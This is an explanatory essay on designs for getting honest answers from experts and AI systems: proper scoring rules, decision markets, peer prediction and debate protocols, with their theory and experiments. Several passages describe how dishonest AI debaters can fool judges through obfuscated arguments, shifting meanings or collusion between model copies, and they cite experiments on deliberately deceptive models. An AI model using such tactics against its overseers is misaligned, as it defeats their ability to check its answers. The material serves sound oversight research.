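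Herrmann and colleagues take the expert's values as given. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) instead look for rules that make an AI agent useful when nobody knows its preferences or abilities. These rules have to reward the agent for being honest and for doing as it is told. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For instance, a surgeon can pretend not to know how you would do after the operation, but an impostor can't produce a correct measurement of your cornea.

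### What a design has to do

The four conditions suggest six requirements for a successful design:

1. Honest advice must be the experts' best strategy, since you can't rely on their goodwill.
2. You must not need the ground truth when you decide, since you can't check the answer and the outcome comes too late.
3. Your effort must stay small as the problem grows, since your time doesn't grow with it.
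4. Honest experts must be able to defend true answers as well as refute false ones, since you need to be right about both.
5. Your predictable errors must not decide the result, since experts who want a high score will look for them.
6. When the design fails, it should leave you uncertain, since you have no other way of noticing a failure.

The second and third requirements are close to restatements of the conditions. The sixth is the least strictly necessary, because a design that was right 95% of the time would meet the near-expert standard even if it never warned you about the other 5%. Meeting all six might still not be enough if a question depends on what you want from life.

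Each design covered so far misses at least one of these requirements. Milgrom and Roberts's competing experts have no reason to hide evidence from you, but you have to read and weigh everything they show you. Liability made sellers honest in the laboratory because the software already stored which treatment each consumer needed. Factored evaluation kept each judge's task small, but Ought's judges still accepted false claims when someone had left out the crucial quotation.

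A design can meet the first requirement even if honesty has only a small advantage. Barnes and colleagues point out that honest play is optimal in a debate if the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. An expert who knows this and wants to win will tell the truth, so you could get the right answer even if you would catch a liar only 51% of the time. Experiments that assign someone to lie can therefore make a design look worse than it would be in use. But so small an advantage is fragile, because the expert may not realize that honesty is the better strategy, or may find a lie easier to prepare. This is one reason to want the much clearer advantage that the OpenAI team was aiming for.

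It also matters how hard the honest strategy is to find. In the earlier procedure that Li and colleagues improve on, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. In their own procedure, following the rules honestly is the best strategy whatever the other side does. An optician would much rather be told that answering truthfully will win than have to work out the surgeon's strategy and find a reply that beats it.

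If the outcome will eventually show which experts were right, the second requirement still allows you to pay them then. If it won't, you have to judge how they reached their answers and what arguments they gave, as Ought concluded for questions like the one about LASIK.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result on the third, counting how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose one expert works out an answer in about a million simple logical steps and writes down every result. The other expert points to a step they say is wrong. As the judge, you read about 20 bits to learn which step it is, and three more for its result and its two inputs. For a billion steps, the total rises only from 23 bits to 33. The result assumes that the experts are all-powerful and the judge never makes a mistake. Checking one logical step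 is also far simpler than deciding whether a trial applies to your eyes.

If nobody can point to the mistake, you could check parts of the argument at random, but this saves effort only if a false answer has to be wrong in many places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, you would need 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, which is more work than checking all 100.

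Li and colleagues describe a more favorable case, in which an expert claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a conclusion and lists 66 that supposedly do. If the conclusion lacks majority support, at least 17 of those 66 entries must be false, so checking 11 at random has a more than 95% chance of exposing at least one. If the expert lists only 50 papers, a single false entry could overturn the result, and you would have to check nearly all of them. Their procedure lets the second expert object that an argument is this sensitive to a single error, and the first expert then loses.

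That rule limits the work, but it conflicts with the fourth requirement when the only arguments for a true answer are sensitive. If LASIK is right for you because of one unusual measurement, an honest surgeon couldn't turn that into 66 separate reasons.

A dishonest expert can also make a false answer too hard to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims, so that the opponent can't find the flaw even when they know there is one. It proposes a partial remedy in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of having to find the flaw. Accepting every argument that nobody has refuted lets false answers win by being complicated, but rejecting every argument that nobody can fully check would also reject many true answers.

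Adding more checks makes the second mistake more likely, as adding more steps did in factored evaluation. Suppose that each check, done correctly, has a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim, and that you do 96% of checks correctly. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, you must require a claim to pass 11 checks in a row to keep the chance of accepting a false one below 5%. But an honest expert with a true claim is then guaranteed only a 64% chance (0.96¹¹) of being accepted. To raise that to about 90%, you would have to do 99% of the checks correctly.

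Under the fifth requirement, random errors are less of a problem than errors an expert can predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment on consultancy, in which a judge hears a single expert argue for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The experts were language models of different strengths. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models, which made the judges less accurate. Similarly, a surgeon who is better at explaining things would be more likely to persuade a patient to accept a wrong recommendation.

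You can limit this by deciding what to check before the expert can influence you. In the schedule example, the organizer first lists every requirement, then picks which ones to check at random. Zhang and colleagues also let the organizer follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random, so the expert can steer the conversation but not all of the checks.

Suppose, finally, that a design settles 70% of questions with 95% accuracy and leaves the rest open. If you guess on those and are right 55% of the time, your overall accuracy is 83%, well short of the expert's. But you know which answers were guesses, and you can treat them differently. You could pay for another examination, or keep your glasses for now, since you can have the operation next year but can't undo it. Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejects a claim that is still open when the reviewer runs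 out of checks, just as it rejects one that fails a check.

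## Paying experts for accuracy or agreement

A surgeon might tell you that you have a 70% chance of passing a driver's eyesight test without glasses next year. You can't check this forecast until next year's result is known. But if you agree now on a formula that sets the surgeon's pay based on the forecast and the result, honesty can be their best strategy, even if they don't care about you.

The obvious formula, paying the surgeon $100 times the probability they gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. A surgeon who thinks you have a 70% chance of passing and says so gets $70 if you pass and $30 if you fail, which averages $58. If they say 100%, they get $100 or nothing, which averages $70.

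A proper scoring rule is a formula under which an expert earns the most, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. A well-known example is the quadratic rule that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In one version, an expert who reports a probability r scores 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − 2r² if it doesn't. The table shows the average score a surgeon can expect if they believe the probability is 70%.

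| Report | Score if you pass | Score if you fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the surgeon reports a probability of r, the average payment is 0.58 − 2(r − 0.7)², so any report other than 70% earns less on average. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) call a rule strictly proper if only an honest report earns the most on average. A flat fee of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because the expert gets it whatever they say.

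The calculation assumes that the expert cares only about the average payment. This is probably truer of an AI system trained to maximize its expected score than of a person who dislikes risk. The rule also rewards knowledge, since an expert with no idea averages 0.50 and one who knows the answer scores 1. But an expert won't look for the answer if doing so costs more than the extra payment.

Above all, paying experts for accuracy requires somebody to observe the outcome. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore tested AI agents on questions from prediction markets. Each question resolves to yes or no on a known date, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. "Will I pass the eyesight test?" is this kind of question, unlike "Should I have the operation?"

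### Experts with a stake in the decision

Small lies cost little under the Brier rule, which is a problem if the expert could profit from your decision. Suppose you pay the surgeon $1,000 times their score for forecasting whether your eyesight will stay stable for two years. The surgeon believes the chance is 70%, but you will have the operation only if they say at least 80%. Saying 80% lowers their forecasting pay by $20 on average but earns them a $2,000 fee for the operation.

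*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate experts for decisions they would not have wanted. You would pay the surgeon $2,000 if you kept your glasses. The fee would then make no difference to them, so the $20 would be enough to keep them honest. This works only if you know what each decision is worth to the surgeon and the event they forecast does not depend on your decision.

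### When you only see the option you chose

Most advice is about what would happen under each option, but you only see the outcome of the option you choose. Suppose an expert knows that treatment A has a 60% chance of working and treatment B has a 5% chance. You will choose the treatment the expert rates higher and score the forecast for that treatment with the Brier rule.

An honest expert averages 0.52, because you choose A and its result is hard to predict. If the expert instead says that A has no chance of working and B has a 5% chance, you choose B, and the expert averages 0.905. The expert does better by steering you to a treatment that will almost certainly fail, because that failure is easy to predict. You won't catch the lie about A, since you never try A.

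The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. He suggested running a prediction market for each option and cancelling the markets for the options you don't choose. In these markets, traders take turns changing a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which their change improves the forecast's score.

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point for the correction. The company then has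 a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty the expert's only best strategy if the forecasts completely determine which option you choose. The expert then has no reason to be accurate about options you will never try.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can have the right incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Once you choose one, you divide the score by the chance it had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and questions less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

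In the energy example, the company might choose wind 99% of the time and solar 1% of the time. It would multiply solar scores by 100, so the correction would still be worth 2/9 of a point on average. But when the company chose solar, the trader would win or lose about 67 points. The company can make the chance of a bad choice as small as it likes, but the smaller the chance, the larger the swings. In a medical decision, the patient would have to accept that a lottery might send them for an operation that looked like the wrong choice in every forecast.

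Even this guarantee holds only for traders who think about one forecast at a time. A trader who plans to trade again might first mislead the others and then profit from correcting them.

Similarly, if finding the ground truth is expensive, you could audit one question in ten, chosen at random, and multiply the scores on those questions by ten. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines occasional audits with compensation like Boutilier's. In its setting, AI agents' own reports of relevance decide which of them receive a scarce resource.

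### Giving the expert a share in the result

Chen and colleagues also found that you can avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every option. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments make the expert recommend the best option and say honestly how good it is. These payments all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in your project.

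In one simple version, the expert recommends an option and predicts that its average value to you will be m. You follow the advice, observe the actual value y, and pay the expert m × y − m²/2. This is like letting the expert buy m shares that pay y each, at a price that rises with every share.

Suppose the best option is worth 6 on average and another is worth 4. An expert who recommends the best option and says 6 expects a payment of 36 − 18 = 18. If they exaggerate and say 8, they expect 48 − 32 = 16. If they recommend the other option and say 4, they expect 16 − 8 = 8.

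Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that you can't also give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about anything else, such as the probability of a particular complication. Any reward for predicting such details would encourage the expert to recommend predictable options. With several experts, you generally can't let any of them bet against your project, and you can't pay them according to how much their reports change your mind.

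This design has an advantage for the surgery patient, who never needs to know what would have happened with glasses. But the patient still needs to measure the outcome on one scale that covers both glasses and surgery. If that measure is a satisfaction rating, a surgeon with shares in it also has a reason to make the patient feel satisfied.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition between experts to remove the need for a lottery. Suppose two experts both know the true chances of success for treatments A and B. You take the more favorable forecast for each treatment, choose the treatment with the highest one, and pay each expert the difference between their score and their rival's. If one expert understates A's chance, you still choose A because of the other's forecast, and the liar loses. If one exaggerates B's chance to 65%, you choose B, but the rival's forecast for B is more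 accurate, so the liar loses again. Neither expert benefits any longer from an easily predicted failure, because the rival can predict it just as easily. Hudson proved that with two or more experts you can always take the best action, though you still have to observe the outcome to score the forecasts.

### Paying experts who predict each other

Now suppose you will never learn the correct answer. One patient in ten has a cornea too thin for surgery, and a doctor's examination gives the right result 80% of the time. You could ask two doctors to examine you independently and pay them if they agree. But when one doctor finds a thin cornea, the other has only a 38% chance of finding one too, because thin corneas are rare and the examination is unreliable, so the first doctor is more likely to be paid for saying "normal".

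In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better method called peer prediction. You treat each doctor's report as a forecast of what the other will say. If the first doctor says "thin", you record a 38% forecast that the second will say "thin". If the first says "normal", you record 22%. You then use the Brier rule to score the forecast against what the second doctor says. A doctor who has found a thin cornea now averages 0.53 by saying "thin" and 0.47 by saying "normal".

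To calculate those forecasts, you need to know how common thin corneas are and how reliable the examinations are, and the doctors have to agree with you about both. Honesty is also the best strategy for one doctor only if the other is honest.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works without the figures if you can ask many experts. Each one gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. You pay them for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of doctors say "thin", but the whole group predicted 20% on average (Prelec uses a geometric average). Each doctor who said "thin" then gets a bonus of log(0.40/0.20), or 0.69, despite being in the minority, while those who said "normal" get log(0.60/0.80), or −0.29.

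This rewards honesty because your own finding is evidence about what others will find. In the two-doctor example, a doctor who finds a thin cornea expects 38% of colleagues to report a thin cornea, while one who finds a normal cornea expects 22% to do so. So you should expect others to underestimate how common your finding is. The argument again assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and that the others answer honestly.

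### Coordinated answers and shared mistakes

Under the Brier version of peer prediction, the two doctors would average 0.63 each if both were honest. If both always said "normal", they would average 0.91 each without examining any patients, and neither would gain by being the only one to switch to honesty.

*The Greedy Doctor Problem* tries to prevent this by paying one doctor only when both say "healthy" and the other only when both say "treatment". Two greedy doctors could still take turns getting paid by agreeing on one diagnosis and then the other, whatever is wrong with the patient. Forbidding them to talk might not help, because each can infer the other's diagnosis from whether the payment arrived. Doctors who think alike might coordinate without any contact.

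Some newer methods pay an expert only for how much their report improves a prediction of someone else's report. If p is the probability of the second doctor's report before you hear the first doctor's, and q is the probability afterwards, the first doctor earns log(q/p). Two doctors who always say "normal" earn nothing, because you could predict the second report without hearing the first. The next table gives the average payment in four cases, assuming that whoever makes the prediction knows how likely each pair of reports is.

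| How the doctors reach their reports | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Both always say "normal" | 0 |
| Two honest, independent examinations | 0.013 |
| Both honestly report the result from one shared machine, right 80% of the time | 0.57 |
| Both say "thin" if you were born in an odd month | 0.69 |

The doctors who used the same machine earned over 40 times as much as those who examined you independently, although their reports were no more accurate. They agreed with each other even when the machine was wrong. The doctors who based their reports on your month of birth earned even more.

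AI systems could easily be in the same position as the doctors with one machine. If two models learned the same false claim from the same websites, each can sincerely repeat it, and each answer helps predict the other. A model that has noticed the error may score lower if it says so. Copies of one model are the extreme case, and they could also pick the same arbitrary rule for choosing answers without communicating.

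### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rewarded language models for improving predictions in this way. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it sees another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the log probability of the first participant's answer, and the predictor does not have to identify the right answer.

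Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed answers should earn more, because somebody who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, while somebody who gets it wrong will find it much harder to guess the right answer. They also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The proof doesn't rule out the birth-month trick, because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on that participant's own answer. They say that collusion needs more research.

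The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The predictor had 135 million parameters.

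This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. The judge's direct verdicts were less accurate than random guesses when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the predictor, and a larger size gap made it more resistant to deception. If this holds for newer models, peer prediction would be very useful to a judge who knows little.

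I would be cautious about relying on this score yet. The deceptive models had been told to deceive, but they weren't trying to beat the score. In the training experiment, only one of the four participants was told to deceive, so it couldn't count on the others to tell the same lie.

The theory also requires more participants than the experiment had. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough participants and predictors, honesty is approximately the best strategy even when participants start with different beliefs. Suppose there are four possible answers, and neither another answer nor a change of starting beliefs alters a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. Their formula then requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors for a 95% chance that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

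*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different measure of how closely two models' reports match over a batch of questions. For the two honest doctors, you multiply the share of patients whom both call "thin" (0.10) by the share whom both call "normal" (0.58), then subtract the product of the two shares on which they disagree (0.16 × 0.16). The result is about 0.032. It halves if one doctor gives the opposite report for a random quarter of patients, and falls to zero if one always says "normal". The method needs many patients, but you don't have to know how common thin corneas are. If one doctor always reports the opposite of what they found, only the sign of the result changes, and the method removes the sign by squaring. You therefore need some other way to tell which label means "thin".

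### Letting a better-informed expert settle the payment

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring experts against the forecast of someone who knows more, since the outcome itself can't be verified. Experts report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. When it closes, you pay all but a few of the experts according to how close their forecasts were to the final one.

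The last few experts get a flat fee. This ensures that the final expert has learned several things that the experts paid for accuracy could not have known. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the final expert is extremely powerful, and that it is hard to guarantee they will have this extra knowledge in a market that anyone can join.

There is little evidence that self-resolving markets work with people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, discusses a market that correctly predicted the results of 75% of attempts to replicate earlier studies. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes, so the result doesn't show how they would have behaved in a self-resolving market. The review warns that traders who know that only the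 final price counts may produce a bubble.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studied AI advisers who can influence the verdict that determines their pay. Suppose honesty earns an adviser γ more than the best lie when the verdict is independent of their report. Let D be the most they can gain from your decision, L the range of possible payments, and ε the largest change their own report can make to the probability of any verdict. Honesty is still the best strategy if

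γ > D + 2Lε.

If payments range from $0 to $100, γ is $20 and D is $5, then ε must be below 7.5%. Multiplying every payment by ten raises this limit to 9.75%, and no increase in payments can raise it above 10%. Higher pay can outweigh a surgeon's fee, but it can't offset a surgeon's skill at talking you into a favorable verdict.

A large crowd makes this worse if you score everybody against the final shared forecast, because the others' reports already contain most of what each adviser knows. In the cases Della Penna analyzes, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as this overlap grows. He recommends using everybody's advice for the decision but leaving out an adviser's own report when setting that adviser's pay. This doesn't help if the other advisers share a mistake or work together.

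In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026), traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the evidence determines how the market resolves. This restores some of the advantages of verifiable statements, but someone still has to assess the evidence.

### How the payment rules meet the six requirements

The table compares the methods against the requirements for a successful design. Self-resolving markets belong in the last column because they also pay experts according to other experts' reports.

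| Requirement | Brier rule | Decision market with a lottery | Shares in the result | Payment based on other experts' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best strategy | Yes, if the expert has no stake in your decision | Yes, for traders who think about one forecast at a time | Yes, for the recommendation and its average value | Only if the other experts are honest |
| No ground truth needed when you decide | Yes, but you need the outcome later | Yes, but you need the outcome later | Yes, but you need to measure the result later | Yes |
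| Your effort stays small | Yes | Yes, but you may have to take a bad option | Yes | Yes, but you may need many experts or questions |
| Honest experts can defend true answers | Yes, once the outcome is known | Yes, for the option you take | Yes, if your measure is fair | Only if the others also find the truth |
| Your predictable errors don't decide the result | Yes | Yes | Not if experts can influence your measure | Yes, but the experts' shared errors might |
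| Failure leaves you uncertain | Partly, because you get a probability | Partly, because you get a probability | No, you get only an average | No, shared mistakes look like agreement |

Even honest reports may not meet the near-expert standard. If both doctors honestly report a thin cornea, the chance that yours is thin is only 64%, because so few patients have thin corneas. If only one doctor reports it, the chance is 10%.

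## Letting experts argue against each other

Two doctors who are paid for agreeing have no reason to point out a mistake that both could report. In a debate, each expert earns more by showing you where the other is wrong, so an expert who notices an error has a reason to mention it. Debate won't help if both sincerely believe the same false thing.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the procedure in five steps:

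1. Both experts see the question.
2. Each expert gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The experts take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which expert said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither expert profits from helping the other.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after the first two answers but Alaska after Alice's reply. The debate should therefore continue until one expert has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

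Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that she can't defend Alaska.

The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say this needs testing, and expect it to hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, an expert who wants to win should tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent could expose a lie.

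In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the surgeon and the optician already want opposite decisions. In a debate, the experts can start out indifferent to the decision, because scoring them against each other gives them opposing goals. But if one of them also earns a fee when you have the operation, winning the debate has to be worth more to that expert than the fee.

Irving and colleagues wanted to train AI systems by having copies of a system debate each other, much as programs had become very good at Go by playing against themselves. If the training worked, you could later rely on the system's answers without holding a debate.

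### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose every statement in a debate has ten possible replies. A debate of six statements could then go a million different ways, and you read only one of them. You can still learn a lot from it, because each expert chose their statements to win. If there were a decisive objection to surgery, the expert arguing against surgery would have raised it.

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only questions whose answers are easy to compute. If one expert may show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku puzzles. If a second expert may reply, it can settle whether there is a proposal with no good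 objection. Each further turn lets it settle harder questions.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play lets the program settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. The experts can debate this by playing a game of Go, and the judge counts the score.

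Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. You ask her how many are in each half of the range, and check that her two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and Bob points out one that is. You ask Alice to split that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and you check whether it is prime. Alice could not have defended any wrong total, and you only had to do some addition and check one number.

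Alice has to commit to a total before the splitting starts. Irving and colleagues found that commitment also mattered in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% when the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't have to and won if the judge made any mistake.

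The PSPACE theorem depends on several idealizations:

- The experts have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- The judge applies a fixed rule and never makes a mistake.
- The question has an exact answer, and every statement has an exact meaning.
- The judge can check whatever the debate finally comes down to. You can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows you the coin.

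Irving and colleagues therefore offer the theorem as an analogy. They wanted experiments to find out whether anything similar holds for people.

### The 2019 trials with people

The OpenAI trials dropped most of these idealizations. Barnes and colleagues had people debate problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and you have to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers had also tried reading-comprehension questions, in which the experts knew a text and the judge saw only quotations. The team preferred physics because the judge would have to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

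In the early debates, experts exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest expert often avoided answering directly. In one debate, the honest expert asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest expert asked what "varying" meant, then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the experts had answered. The experts often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their cases in slightly different words.

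A dishonest expert could also mislead the judge while making only true claims, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. The honest expert then had to spend the debate attacking that framework, which seemed to work less well than presenting their own.

The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both experts write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and may object to the other's claims or to how they fit together. The other expert can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest expert choose which objection to pursue.

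This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest expert says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The expert argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If you challenge the second number, they say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If you object that this counts 5 twice, they say that "between" excludes 5.

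You could clear this up with one question, but the physics debates had many such ambiguities and little room to explain them. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The iceberg does displace more water if "the iceberg" means only the ice. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest expert switched between these meanings depending on which step the honest expert attacked.

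The team's remedy was cross-examination. When an expert makes a statement, you save a copy of that expert, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent is disputing, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest expert can point out that the spilling doesn't follow. If different copies give different answers, the honest expert can show the judge the contradiction. The judge doesn't have to read the questioning unless one of the experts quotes it.

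A saved copy of an AI system can answer questions about an earlier statement, but human experts need a workaround. One option is to put two people on each side, where the partner who answers questions about a statement has seen the debate only up to that statement. Another is to let an expert who gets an unexpected answer replay the debate from that point. This requires some good faith, because an expert who is losing could keep going back.

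In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose correct answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice, but they had only a few examples and tested their rules mostly on themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study of free-text debate, describes the OpenAI experiments as small-scale trials on tricky questions, meant to explore the limits of the best possible debate. Cross-examination also rewards an expert for giving answers that its copies can predict but its opponent can't. Since the opponent may be a copy too, Barnes's team worried that training would be unstable.

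### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In one debate, Barnes played both experts, arguing over whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that it would squirt farther from one. As the honest expert, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

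Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*, a December 2020 report. Both experts know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. A few bad steps are enough to make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that you are unlikely to find a bad one by checking at random.

For example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and for some very large numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest expert can argue that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest expert can't say which. The dishonest expert can then split each range again. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in a debate, because a judge might realize that checking the quick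 test is much easier than ruling out every factor.

They also describe a general recipe for arguing for a false statement F. You choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claim both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but nobody knows which. You can defend each claim with two more in the same way, so after seven rounds you have 128 claims, only one of which is false. In a physics debate, A would be something that sounds relevant and that an honest expert might say.

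Suppose a dishonest expert gives you an argument with 100 plausible steps. Every step is necessary, and exactly one is false. You have time to check three. If you choose them at random, you have a 3% chance of finding the false step. If 30 of the steps were false, you would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one.

An honest expert may also need 100 steps, all of them true. If you check three of them, you will find nothing wrong, but you would also find nothing wrong 97% of the time in a dishonest argument with one false step in 100. If the two kinds of argument are equally common, passing this check raises the chance that an argument is sound from 50% to only about 51%.

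If you accepted every such argument unless somebody found a flaw, you would be right about all the sound arguments and 3% of the flawed ones, or 51.5% of the total. If you rejected them all, you would be right 50% of the time, and every honest expert with a complicated case would lose. Both results are far below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted.

Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the expert to their real opinion, but an honest one may not either, because the expert has to replace intuitions with steps that a layperson can check. Honest arguments can also be very long. The one they wrote out for one of their physics questions had about 30 points before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about one of these points to side with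 the honest expert.

The evidence for the problem has limits. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the team's examples, the reply was "Not systematically". If new experts could usually find those flaws, the problem would be less serious than it seemed to the people who built the arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if experts have limited computing power, you can essentially trust only the conclusions that you could verify with as much computing power as the experts have. This rules out much of what experts know. A surgeon who has examined thousands of eyes may be right to be 90% confident that LASIK won't suit you, but may not be able to write down an argument that you could check step by step.

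### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this limit and try to save the judge as much time as possible within it. In the simplest version of their procedure, the first expert writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The second expert points to one step they think is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and if it is sound, the first expert wins.

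An expert can't hide a flaw in such an argument, because the second expert can examine every step and predict which ones you would reject. In the factoring example, the dishonest expert would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is far too much work. The procedure is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest expert and the human judge. The honest expert does only slightly more work than the reasoning requires, even if the dishonest expert has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

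People don't always agree about a step, so another version of the procedure uses probabilities. Suppose you want to know whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI system reviews the published studies and leaves one out because it has a clear flaw. The system must also estimate what percentage of people would agree about the flaw, and it answers 75%. If its opponent disputes the estimate, you ask a group of people whether they see the flaw. The first system wins if close to 75% of them do.

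Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final conclusion by less than K times ε, for some number K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this.

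The number of judgments doesn't depend on the length of the argument as long as K doesn't, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed judgment about 20 million times, because it has to measure people's agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. An argument with 100 necessary steps can have a K of about 100, which would multiply this by 10,000. The protocol may use these numbers to keep the proof simple, and a tighter analysis might need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't show that a few would be enough.

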